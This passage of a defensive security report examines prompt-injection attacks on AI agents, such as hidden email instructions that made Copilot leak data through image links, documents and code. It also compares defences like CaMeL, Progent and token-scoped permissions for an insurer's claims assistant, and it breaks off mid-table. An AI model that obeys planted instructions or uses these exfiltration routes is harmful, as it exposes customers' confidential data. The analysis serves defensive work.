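The same team, now at the network security company Cato Networks, later found three more such attacks, which Simonovich (2026) disclosed in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026. Each began with an email, as in EchoLeak. When Copilot processed the email during an ordinary request, it followed the attacker's instructions and collected material that the employee's account could open. Microsoft has a filter for such attacks, but according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the instructions could pass as legitimate requests.

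The ReLeak attacks differed in how the data left:

| Exit | How it worked | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Copilot put the data in the web address of an image. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched the image and so passed the data to the attacker's server | 15 November 2026 |
| Document | Copilot put such an address in a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. Microsoft's background software then visited the address, even if the chat had ended | 11 November 2026 |
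| Code | Copilot ran Python code that sent the data directly, although Microsoft's documentation described the code's environment as closed to outgoing traffic | 17 September 2026 |

The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the slowest fix took between 87 and 109 days. EchoLeak took longer to fix, at roughly five months, but in the meantime a company using Copilot could do little about the newer flaws except restrict what Copilot could access.

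According to Infosecurity Magazine, Cato knew of no customers who had suffered from the attacks. This is only mildly reassuring, because Cato cannot inspect the logs of every company that uses Copilot, and Microsoft and its customers would know better.

Microsoft blocked the specific routes that EchoLeak and ReLeak used to send data out, but Copilot could still mistake an outsider's email for instructions. Trusted Microsoft services were also used repeatedly to send data out. Between the two disclosures, Varonis found SearchLeak, which sent data out through Bing's image search after the victim clicked a link, as described in SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) recorded that flaw as patched by mid-June. Within about two months, Cato's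 researchers had reported another route through Bing.

A list of approved addresses gives little protection if a server on the list will contact any other address on request. When the insurer approves a service for the claims assistant, its engineers should check whether the service fetches links, previews images or opens attachments.

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, though Cato sells AI security products and benefits from that conclusion. The evidence supports the conclusion about how attacks get in, but three successful attacks don't show how many others Microsoft's filter now stops.

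### Training models to ignore planted instructions, and detecting them

One family of defences tries to make the model ignore instructions in data. Two well-known methods, StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct response does not follow it. This adds no extra step when the model runs, and the original tests of both methods found attack success rates near zero.

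Those tests used a fixed set of attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker knows the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study that tested adaptive attacks using GCG, an automated method that searches for strings of tokens that make a model comply. The attack success rate against StruQ rose to nearly 100% on one benchmark and to between 80% and 100% on another. Against SecAlign it rose to 88% and 46%.

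Other defences use detectors that inspect text before the model reads it and remove or block anything suspicious. A detector can be a small classifier or a second language model. If it is a language model, planted text can mislead it too. One detector, Attention Tracker, separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on a different benchmark. After attackers made a simple change to the separators in their text, it missed every attack.

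Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest test of these two families. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had been reported to stop nearly all attacks, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Human testers eventually got past all twelve.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They planted instructions in the files, settings and program output that the agents would read. The models included small open-weight ones from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, as well as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Over 26,220 attacked runs without a defence, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time, ranging from 3.2% for the most resistant model to 41.9% for the least. A model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning only weakly predicted its resistance.

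Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on selected cases where attacks often succeeded. With general chat-safety classifiers in place, about 44% of attacks still succeeded. Adding warnings to the agent's instructions cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models then did worse at their ordinary tasks. This is a very good result for a few sentences of text, and the insurer should put such a warning in its system prompt. But the attackers did not adapt to the warning, and 14.3% is far too high for an assistant that can mail out customers' files.

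### CaMeL on a claims email

System designs instead use ordinary software to limit what can happen when planted text does mislead the model. In CaMeL, one of the best known, a program determines which tools the agent will use, and that program is written before the agent reads any outside text.

Suppose a handler asks the claims assistant to answer the latest email about claim 4471. An attachment to that email contains hidden text that tells the assistant to look up a neighbour's claim and mail it to an outside address. A CaMeL version of the assistant would work roughly like this:

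1. A planning model sees the handler's request and a list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the customer's question, looks up claim 4471, drafts an answer and sends it to the address in the claim record.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email and labels it as text from outside.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the question. If it obeys the hidden text, the most it can do is return a misleading question.
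4. The interpreter looks up claim 4471, using the number from the handler's request. It labels the record with the people who may see it, namely this customer and the insurer's staff.
5. The second model drafts the answer, and the interpreter gives the draft the labels of both the email and the claim record.
6. Before sending, the interpreter checks a rule that the insurer's engineers wrote in code. Every recipient must have permission to see everything that went into the message. The customer passes, so the reply goes out.

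The neighbour's claim stays in the database because no line of the program looks it up, and the email cannot add one that does. If the planner had mistakenly taken the reply address from the email, the check in step 6 would have rejected the attacker's address.

The hidden text can still affect the wording of the draft. It might lead the second model to write that the insurer has accepted the claim in full, so a handler should read the reply before it goes out. CaMeL also does nothing about a false payout limit in the claims manual if the insurer has labelled the manual as trusted.

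The CaMeL paper demonstrates another gap, called a side channel. If the program sends a holding reply only when a claim exceeds £10,000, anyone who receives that reply learns something about the size of the claim, even though the message contains no figure and every label is correct.

FIDES, a related design, labels everything the agent handles for trustworthiness and confidentiality. Software checks these labels before allowing the agent to use a tool. If the agent tried to mail out the neighbour's claim after reading the hostile attachment, the software would block the request because it depended on untrusted text. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. If an engineer at the insurer connected a new mailbox and forgot to label it, the software would treat its contents like the handler's own words.

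A fixed plan is also inflexible. If the customer's email mentions a second claim, the program for claim 4471 cannot look it up. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that general-purpose agents must be able to change their plans, and that these changes give untrusted text another way to influence the agent. They would let a language model judge proposed changes only from a short structured description, not the raw text, and would leave ambiguous cases to a person.

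This objection is weaker for the claims assistant than for a general-purpose agent. Most claims emails need one of a few sequences of steps, and the insurer's engineers could write those in advance. When none fits, the assistant can hand the email to a person.

### Attack success, task completion and cost

Attacks have succeeded much less often in tests of system designs than in tests of training or detectors. The results below come from AgentDojo, but the researchers used different models, so the rows are not a fair ranking.

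| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, tested with OpenAI's o3 | None of the kinds it was designed to stop | 77% under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent | 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens |
| AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.4% without attacks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent | Extra checks that increase with the number of tool actions |
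| SPILLWAY, tested with GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Qwen3 8B | None with the standard attack | Highest average under attack among the defences in the same test | Less than one extra model call and half a second per task |
| MELON, Progent and DRIFT, tested with the same three models | Some in 7 to 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task set | Lower averages than SPILLWAY | 2.2 to 13.6 extra model calls per task, and up to 22.7 seconds, on Qwen3 8B |

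Narisetty and colleagues quote the CaMeL figures from its designers. AgentSys, from Wen and colleagues, gives each tool call to a separate worker agent. The worker reads the outside text and returns only an answer in a fixed format, so the text never enters the main agent's input. Before the researchers added a checker, this separation reduced the attack success rate to 2.19%. On ASB, another benchmark, the full system let through 4.25% of attacks.

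The remaining figures come from *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, November 2026). SPILLWAY checks where an action is going. In general, the agent may write to an address if the user named it or if a tool returned it in a proper address field, such as the sender of an email, but not if the address appears only in the body of a message. The check adds little overhead because it is a simple lookup.

SPILLWAY also removes text that looks like planted instructions, and its rules are written to detect the format of AgentDojo's standard attack. An attacker would not use that format, so the zero result partly reflects knowledge of the test. The address check is more convincing, because an attacker cannot get past it just by rewording the instructions. Lim and colleagues also tried attacks from a released tool that uses reinforcement learning to improve them, and on average 0.6% succeeded. They replayed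 these attacks without tuning them to SPILLWAY, so a determined attacker might do better.

The insurer would have a more specific problem with SPILLWAY. When an attacker emails the claims assistant, the attacker's address appears in a proper address field. If hidden instructions made the assistant include another customer's details in its reply, a check on the recipient alone could let the reply through. CaMeL would stop the reply because the attacker would not be allowed to see the other customer's claim. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven system designs and found that only three, including CaMeL and FIDES, fully covered data confidentiality. The others mainly controlled actions.

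AgentDojo, the benchmark behind all of these results, has two weaknesses. Xiang and colleagues point out that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions partway through, so inflexible designs appear more useful than they might be in practice. Its attacks are also fixed in advance, as were those in the early tests of StruQ and SecAlign.

Narisetty and colleagues therefore ran an adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and averaged the results over three runs. Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote by hand with Progent's design in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time.

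The lower figure probably means that this attack was no better than the standard ones, and it doesn't show that adapting the attack makes Progent safer. The researchers tried only one template and did not use an automated search such as GCG. A model this small may also be too weak to carry out a complicated attack, which would make any defence look better. Progent lets a language model write and update its rules, and Xiang and colleagues think an attacker could target that model through the text it reads. The test is a good sign for system designs, but it is much less thorough than the tests that broke the twelve earlier defences.

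The choice also depends on whether the organisation already has an agent. Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools, while CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent. If the insurer were building its claims assistant from scratch, CaMeL would be the better fit. If the assistant were already in service, rules on each tool call would be a sensible first improvement.

### The argument that injection cannot be fixed inside the model

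Many researchers have concluded that no amount of training will fully solve prompt injection. OpenAI, as Narisetty and colleagues quote it, considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model reads instructions and data in one stream, with nothing that reliably separates them.
2. Training can make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but cannot guarantee that it never will.
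3. An attacker can try many times and learn from the failures.
4. Some attacks will therefore succeed, so an organisation that cannot accept a leak needs controls outside the model.

Today's models take in instructions and data as a single stream, but the evidence doesn't rule out a future model with separate channels for each. StruQ was a step in that direction. It trains the model to treat text in the data slot differently, but the model still learns the distinction from examples, and adaptive attacks overcame it. Even a perfect separation of channels wouldn't resolve the case of the customer's request to use a new address, because the assistant has to understand it as a request in order to be useful.

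The lack of a guarantee is easier to accept if the failure rate is very low. Insurers employ people even though they can't promise never to fall for a fraudulent letter. Model developers have also made progress. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent against an adaptive attack tool, and a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred. Anthropic's newer models may well do better.

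Narisetty and colleagues describe this as a failure probability that "climbs toward certainty under repetition", which overstates the result. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed almost every time:

1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 0.99

The measured figure was 63.0%, so some attack goals were much harder to achieve than others, and over a third were not achieved in any of the hundred attempts. This is real resistance, but a 63% chance of a leak would still be unacceptable to the insurer. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an independent 2026 study in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested, including leading models with their defences switched on.

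Repeated attempts may be harder in practice than in a test. The insurer could notice a hundred strange emails, and an attacker who gets no reply learns little about why an attempt failed. However, an attacker can practise elsewhere, such as on their own subscription to the same product or on a private copy of an open-weight model, and might then send the insurer only the one email that works. Cato's researchers found the ReLeak attacks by having AI agents write and test malicious prompts, and criminals can do the same.

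Controls outside the model also fail, which is the strongest reason to doubt the conclusion. Researchers got past both Salesforce's link control and the closed environment for Copilot's code, which were ordinary software. Such a control works only if it covers every exit, and companies have repeatedly missed one.

Even so, an uncovered exit is easier to repair than a model that can be misled. Engineers can close the exit and test that it stays closed. A developer can train the model against a sentence that misled it, but cannot show that a different wording will fail. The insurer should use a model with good resistance and put a warning in its system prompt, because both reduce the number of attacks that reach the outer controls. It should then set those controls assuming that some email will eventually get the model to ask for another customer's claim.

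## Identities, permissions and policy limits

If a hostile email gets the claims assistant to request another customer's file, the database returns or refuses the file based on the permissions of the account that made the request, regardless of what the email said. The insurer therefore has to decide in advance what each person and program may do, and enforce those decisions somewhere the model can't change them.

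### Three kinds of policy limits

Suppose the insurer wants to stop the assistant from promising payment before a handler has approved a claim. A contract or licence can forbid using the assistant this way. Training or an instruction in the system prompt can make the model unlikely to write such a promise. Software outside the model can hold back every letter on a claim until the claims system shows a handler's approval.

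| | Contract or licence terms | Behaviour trained into the model or requested in its instructions | Permissions enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the limit | The provider or licensor, as far as the agreement allows | Anyone who can alter the weights or the system prompt | Administrators of the database, mail server and other systems |
| How people notice a breach | A complaint, an audit or the provider's monitoring, often much later | Somebody reads a bad output, or a test happens to produce one | The log shows a refused attempt, but a request that a faulty rule allows looks normal |
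| After fine-tuning | Still binding, with no effect on what the model can do | May weaken or disappear | Unchanged |
| Against hostile input | Stops nothing, but may settle who pays for the damage | Works most of the time | Holds if every route passes through the check and the input can't alter the rules |

The thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face show that outsiders can deliberately remove trained refusals. The insurer could also weaken a refusal by accident, for example by fine-tuning on letters that nearly all approve payment. The system prompt would be unchanged, but the model might follow it less reliably. The insurer should retest refusals whenever it trains a new adapter.

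*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) classes the limits in published defences as statistical if they depend on a classifier or trained behaviour that an unfamiliar input could fool, and deterministic if they hold whatever the model outputs. A deterministic limit can still be a bad one, because the software will reliably enforce even a rule that lets the assistant write to any address.

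Software is also poor at judging meaning. It can hold back every letter on an unapproved claim, but it can't reliably recognise a promise, because a model can phrase one in many different ways. The insurer has to rely on the model's training and on a handler who reads the draft to control the wording of letters.

### Access control from the training data to the tools

An attacker can do harm at several points in the system, and each needs its own list of who may do what. For the claims assistant, a sensible set would be:

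| Action | Who may do it | What the limit prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the training letters | The data team, with a second person approving each batch | One person poisoning the adapter unnoticed |
| Publish a model to production | A release engineer who did not train it, and only with a valid signature | The same person planting and releasing a backdoor |
| Read the weights | The account of the server that runs the model, and a few engineers | An attacker copying the adapter |
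| Query the model | Logged-in handlers, up to a set number of requests | Strangers typing instructions directly |
| Search a document in the index | People who may open the original document | The assistant quoting a file that its reader may not see |
| Call a tool | The assistant, for the current task and with checked inputs | A planted instruction reaching the whole database |

Permissions on the index are easy to get wrong because it holds copies of documents. Suppose the fraud team's notes are in a restricted folder, and the indexing program can read every folder. A handler who asks the assistant about a repair firm may then receive the notes, even though she isn't allowed to open the file itself.

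To prevent this, the index must store each passage with the list of people who may read the original. The search software removes the passages that the handler may not read, then selects the k best of those that remain. If it selected the k best first, it could then remove all of them and return nothing, even when the handler was entitled to read several other useful pages. Permissions also change, so when someone leaves the fraud team, the index needs the new list promptly.

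Telling the model to keep the notes secret would be a much weaker control, since the notes would already be in its input.

Programs also need their own identities. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) uses the term non-human identity for any digital identity that does not belong to a person, such as a service account, an access key or an agent. If the assistant has a separate identity, the insurer can tell from its logs whether a handler opened a file herself or the assistant opened it on her behalf.

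Kurtz and Krawiecka also describe just-in-time access, in which a system grants a right when a task needs it and withdraws it when the task ends. An agent that works only this way has zero standing privilege, meaning it holds no access between tasks. This would have limited the damage from malware like the backdoored LiteLLM release, because a stolen credential that expires in ten minutes is far less useful to an attacker than a permanent password.

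### The confused deputy

When a program has more authority than the person using it, that person may be able to trick it into using the extra authority for them. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. The name comes from a 1988 example by Norm Hardy, which *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing file. A user without access to the directory named the billing file as the place for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

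*Proof-of-Continuity* defines the problem for a user U, a deputy D, an object o and a right r, such as the right to write to o:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user does not have the right.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy does.
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence, D exercises r on o.

This definition is too broad. The user's request also causes the compiler to write its ordinary statistics to a file that the user may not touch, which is legitimate. The error occurs only when the compiler uses its own authority to write to a file that the user chose. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the error more precisely as confusing the authority to act with the choice of what to act on.

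An AI agent can become a confused deputy without any hidden instructions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent answers because it is allowed to open the personnel database, even though the employee is not. Similarly, a claims assistant that could read every file would show a neighbour's file to a handler who asked out of curiosity.

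A hostile email is harder to deal with because the assistant now has requests from two people. The handler asked it to write a reply, and the stranger who wrote the email asked it for somebody else's file. The framework paper's definition compares the agent's permissions only with those of the logged-in user. A check based on that definition would stop the curious handler, but it would let the stranger use anything the handler could open.

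### One powerful account

Suppose the insurer has 200,000 claim files, and one handler is responsible for 60 of them, including claim 4471. She asks the assistant to answer the latest email about that claim, but an attachment contains hidden instructions to collect other customers' files and send them to an outside address.

In the simplest design, the assistant logs on to everything through one service account, whose password is in a settings file. Because different handlers need different claims, the account can read all 200,000 files. It can also send email to any address. When the hijacked model requests a stranger's file, the database confirms that the service account may read it and returns it. The mail server accepts the model's outgoing message because the account is allowed to send it. The log records only that the assistant read some files, so an investigator may struggle to work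 out which handler's request began the theft.

### The handler's own short-lived permissions

In a safer design, the assistant borrows the handler's permissions for one task:

1. The handler logs in and opens claim 4471.
2. A permission service checks her identity and issues a token, a short-lived digital pass that names her, the assistant and the task. It expires after ten minutes.
3. The assistant's software attaches the token to each tool request. The model never sees it and so cannot reveal it.
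4. The database reads the token and checks whether this handler may open the requested file.
5. When the task ends, the permission service cancels the token.

A request for a file outside the handler's 60 now fails, but the hijacked assistant could still collect all 60 because the handler is allowed to read them. The insurer can remove most of this risk by limiting the token to claim 4471 and to the addresses already in that claim's record.

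| What a hijacked assistant could do | One service account | The handler's permissions | The handler's permissions, for this claim only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim files it could read | 200,000 | 60 | 1 |
| Addresses it could write to | Any | Any that the handler may use | Those in the claim record |
| How long a stolen credential works | Until somebody changes the password | Up to ten minutes | Up to ten minutes |
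| Name in the log | The assistant | The handler and the assistant | The handler, the assistant and the claim |

The third column still allows a serious breach, so "the assistant has the same access as the user" is a weaker assurance than it seems. In the last column, the attacker can do little more than send a misleading letter to the customer whose claim it is.

The assistant needs its own narrow permissions for work it does without a handler, such as sorting overnight email. Ordinary software, not the model, could match each email to a claim and issue a token that lets the assistant read that claim and save a draft. Because criminals can forge a sender's address, a handler should read each draft in the morning before anything is sent.

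### Passing authority from one agent to another

The limits on an agent's delegated permissions can be lost when it hands work to another agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only read access. One of the messages contains a request for a payment. The agent passes this request, but not the read-only restriction, to a second agent that handles finance. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the order. The service can check which agent is calling, but it cannot detect that the order came from an email.

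*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* would limit the last agent to whatever everybody in the chain may do:

effective authority = A_user ∩ A_first agent ∩ A_finance agent

Each A is a set of permitted actions, and ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in every set. The first agent has permission only to read, so the payment fails.

If this rule applied to everything, it would also break Hardy's compiler, which has to write statistics that its users are not allowed to write. Similarly, the claims assistant must add entries to a security log that handlers cannot edit. The insurer can keep the rule for anything that a user, an email or the model selects, and let the assistant's software use its own authority for fixed bookkeeping.

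### Checking the inputs as well as the tool

Many agents have a list of permitted tools but no check on how they use them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three popular kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools the model can use, but by default none checked whether the values the model supplied were allowed before running the tool. Developers can add such a check, and Stripe's access keys also limit which kinds of operation are possible.

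Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration used a fixed output in place of a misled model. The output was a correctly formatted request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it. His own tool, ScopeGate, refused the same request because the new account was not on a list that a person had approved. ScopeGate checks the tool's name, the permitted values, the amount of money and a safeguard against repeated payments, and refuses any request that fails a check or causes an error.

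Such a check blocks a forbidden payment whatever caused the request, whether a backdoor in the model or a hostile email processed by a model without one. This gives the insurer some protection against backdoors that it has no reliable way to find.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised requests from a language model that adapted its requests after each refusal. It also allowed all ten harmless requests in the test. However, one person both built and tested the tool, and with only ten harmless requests, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as about one in four. The first version also had a bug. It checked whether each amount exceeded the maximum, but let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value for which that comparison is always false.

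### Progent's rules for each task

Writing rules by hand for every possible request would be a lot of work. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write them instead. For the claims assistant, Progent would work roughly like this:

1. The rule-writing model reads the handler's request and the list of tools, but not the customer's email. It writes rules such as "allow a database query only for claim 4471".
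2. Ordinary software compares each tool request with the rules and blocks anything that no rule allows.
3. After a tool returns a result, the rule-writing model may propose new rules. It might limit outgoing mail to the address in the claim record, for example.
4. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic exactly, checks whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones did not.
5. If they allow nothing new, Progent applies them at once. Otherwise it needs approval, from a person or from a setting that somebody chose beforehand.

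If A(P) is the set of tool requests that the rules P allow, Progent accepts new rules P′ automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An email can therefore mislead the rule-writing model but cannot widen the assistant's permissions without approval.

Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, though the number fell slightly for some models. Progent's extra calls to a language model make each task slower.

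In these tests, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by setting Progent to approve every request for wider permissions. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the low attack rates came from the quality of the rules. The initial rules, without updates, reduced the AgentDojo attack rate to 2.5%. This is encouraging, but it means the experiments behind the headline figures did not test Progent's main guarantee.

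Mellafe Zuvic argues that no rule should come from a language model, even indirectly, so he would reject the design. His position is too strict for the first set of rules, which the model writes before it reads anything from outside, but it is a fair objection to the later ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent to relax its rules. The approval step addresses this risk only if somebody uses it properly.

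How well the rules work also depends on the model that writes them. When Weng and colleagues tested Progent, some attacks succeeded with DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o-mini because those models wrote rules that were too loose, but none succeeded with Kimi 2.6. The insurer could reduce this risk by having its engineers write permanent rules that always take priority, such as a ban on mailing claim files to addresses outside the claim.

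### Signed instructions

NCS, a system from Weng and colleagues, goes further and requires a signature on the plan. A member of staff approves a worksheet in advance that lists each step with its permitted tool and inputs. Each step contains the hash of the next, and the signature covers the first hash and the number of steps, so nobody can add, remove or reorder steps without detection. While the agent runs, the software releases one step at a time and rejects any tool request that doesn't match it.

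The researchers tested NCS on AgentDojo and on 30 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated office. They also ran a test in which the attacker tried to change details such as the payee or amount, but not the tool.

| Test | Without NCS | With NCS |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-Chat: successful attacks | 69.4% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-Chat: tasks completed without attacks | 83.3% | 75.0% |
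| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini: successful attacks | 44.4% | 8.3% |
| Changed payment details, DeepSeek-Chat: successful attacks | 51.8% | 0% |
| Simulated office: successful attacks | 20.0% | 0% |
| Simulated office: tasks fully completed without attacks | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Simulated office: tasks fully completed under attack | 3.3% | 13.3% |

The remaining 8.3% for GPT-4o-mini came from one attack that only had to make the model mention a certain hotel, which NCS doesn't prevent because it controls only actions.

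It is hard to tell how many tasks NCS causes to fail. The drop from 16.7% to 13.3% is a single task out of 30, and one model, GPT-5 Reasoning, completed more AgentDojo tasks with NCS than without it. Under attack, Kimi 2.6 completed more banking tasks with NCS than with Progent (86.8% versus 77.1%), but fewer office tasks (76.0% versus 88.0%).

Checking the signature and hashes took less than 1.2 milliseconds, but under attack whole tasks took about 18 times as long because the agent stopped and replanned after each refusal. At that rate, a 20-second reply would take six minutes. The insurer could hand a task to a person after two refusals, which would save time and draw attention to the email.

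Weng and colleagues say that NCS is not meant for agents that choose their tools and inputs freely as they go. It would suit the insurer's payment letters, which follow the same steps every time, better than an unusual complaint that needs a few unplanned searches.

### Permitted steps with a harmful result

Suppose the handler is responsible for both claim 4471 and a neighbour's claim, and the assistant has her full permissions. It reads both files and sends a reply to the customer on claim 4471. Her permissions allow each step, but if the reply contains the neighbour's bank details, the sequence is a data breach. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn more generally that authorised steps can add up to an outcome that nobody approved.

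*DelegateGuard* (2026) offers a proof that a monitor cannot stop a leak to an authorised destination that an outsider can observe if it ignores both the content and the quantity of what an agent sends. In the example, an honest reply and a reply with the neighbour's bank details use the same tool and go to the same recipient, so this kind of monitor has to allow both or block both.

The insurer could, for example, supply the missing information with CaMeL's labels, which follow each piece of data into the draft and would stop the neighbour's details from going to the wrong customer. It is simpler to start each claim with an empty input and a token for that claim alone, which keeps the neighbour's details out of the draft.

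A limit on each payment does not cap the total paid. If the insurer gave the assistant a refund tool with a limit of £1,000 per payment, 30 refunds of £900 would each be allowed and would together cost £27,000. To cap the total, the software would have to keep a running sum of payments for each claim and each day.

A token limited to one claim can still allow too much access. File 4471 might contain a fraud investigator's note about the customer, and a hostile email could cause the assistant to quote the note in its reply, even though the file, the tool and the recipient were all correct. The insurer should hide such notes from the assistant unless a task needs them.

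Other attacks involve no forbidden data. Shi and colleagues concede that Progent cannot stop an attacker from steering an agent towards one of several valid options. If planted text made the assistant keep recommending the same repair firm, the insurer would have to notice the pattern across many letters to detect the attack.

### Asking a person to approve

When rules can't settle a question, the usual solution is to ask a person for approval. In the Progent tests, only 6% of rule changes needed approval, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed them. Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would never allow unrestricted payments or accept an attacker's address, which partly explains why no attack succeeded. Most real reviewers will be less careful than that, though more careful than the simulated user who approved everything.

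Frequent approval requests make careful review less likely. A handler who must approve each of the 50 letters she sends a day will approve about 11,000 in a working year. If one in 10,000 is hostile, she will see roughly one a year, after thousands of harmless ones. By then, she will probably no longer be reading every recipient's address.

The insurer could require approval only when the assistant is about to write to a new address or open a second claim. At two requests a week, the approver would see about 100 a year. An attack that tried to send data to a stranger would almost always trigger a request, so the approver would have to find one bad request in about 100 instead of one in 11,000.

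Ordinary software should generate the approval screen, which should show the actual recipient, the attachments and the claims that the assistant has read. A summary from the model would be dangerous, since a hijacked model could describe a theft as a routine reply. Managers should not judge handlers only on speed, because that would penalise careful checking.

### What IBM's breach surveys can show

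The best-known figures on access control for AI come from an annual study that IBM sponsors. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) reported that 97% of that 13% lacked proper AI access controls. A further 8% of organisations did not know whether their AI systems had been breached.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) studied 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach of some kind. About 78 of them, or 13%, reported a breach involving AI, and perhaps two or three of those 78 had proper controls. The 13% therefore applies only to organisations that had suffered a breach.

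Of 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, about one in five reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of these lacked proper AI access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) puts the share with AI incidents at 21%. Across all 602 organisations, 40% used access controls on AI models and data.

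These numbers allow a rough comparison. If 60% of the whole sample lacked controls, and 92% of the 21% with AI incidents did, the share among the remaining 79% was:

(60 − 0.21 × 92) / 0.79 ≈ 51%

Of the organisations with AI incidents, 92% lacked controls, compared with about 51% of the others, though IBM may have worded the two questions differently.

IBM's study does not show that missing controls caused the incidents. An organisation that neglects access control may neglect much else, and IBM admits that it cannot determine how far omitted factors explain the results. With hindsight, a company whose AI system was attacked is likely to decide that its controls were not "proper", whatever it thought before. The study also includes no organisations that avoided a breach altogether.

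The samples are not random, the answers are self-reported, and IBM sells products for controlling access. Each edition also uses different organisations, so the fall from 97% to 92% is not evidence of improvement. The study cannot establish that the missing controls led to stolen data and disruption, although IBM's 2025 announcement linked them with the words "As a result".

The reported causes are more useful for deciding what to check. In IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the two most common were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins, and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. Both are ordinary security problems in the systems around a model. According to Emerging Europe, only 46% of organisations said they secured the non-human identities in their AI work.

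### AI tools that staff use without approval

The insurer's permissions don't apply to AI tools it doesn't know about, which security staff call shadow AI. A handler who is behind with her letters might paste a customer's claim into a free chatbot, which puts the text on another company's server under terms nobody at the insurer has read. She might also connect a personal AI assistant to her work mailbox. That assistant would read the same hostile emails as the official one, with access to the whole mailbox and none of the insurer's checks.

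In IBM's studies, the share of incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% in 2025 to 43% in 2026, and Cybersecurity Dive also reports that it more than doubled. The 2025 announcement gave its figure as a share of organisations, not incidents, so the two may not be exactly comparable. Some of the rise could also come from better detection. Emerging Europe reports that only 29% of organisations regularly audited for unapproved AI, so the rest could easily have missed some.

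Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million in the 2026 study, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. As with access controls, the difference may reflect other weaknesses in the organisations that had these breaches.

A written ban will not show the insurer which AI tools its staff are using. Emerging Europe recommends checking network traffic, browser data, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. The insurer can also set its mail system to require an administrator's approval before any outside program connects to a mailbox. It should ask handlers found using another tool why they did so, since the approved assistant may be too slow or may refuse work they need to do.

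## Theft of models by file access and by queries

An intruder on the file server can copy the claims assistant's model. Anyone with permission to use the assistant can keep its answers, and enough answers may let them build an imitation of the model or recover parts of the letters it was trained on.

### Three losses, and who should worry about each

Copying the weight files gives the thief the whole model. The thief can then run it on their computers without the owner's query limits, logs or safety filters, and the owner cannot take it back. Distillation produces only an imitation but needs no break-in. Someone who recovers training data may want only the confidential text the model memorised.

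These losses matter very differently to an insurer and to a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models.

| Loss | For a frontier developer | For the insurer |
|---|---|---|
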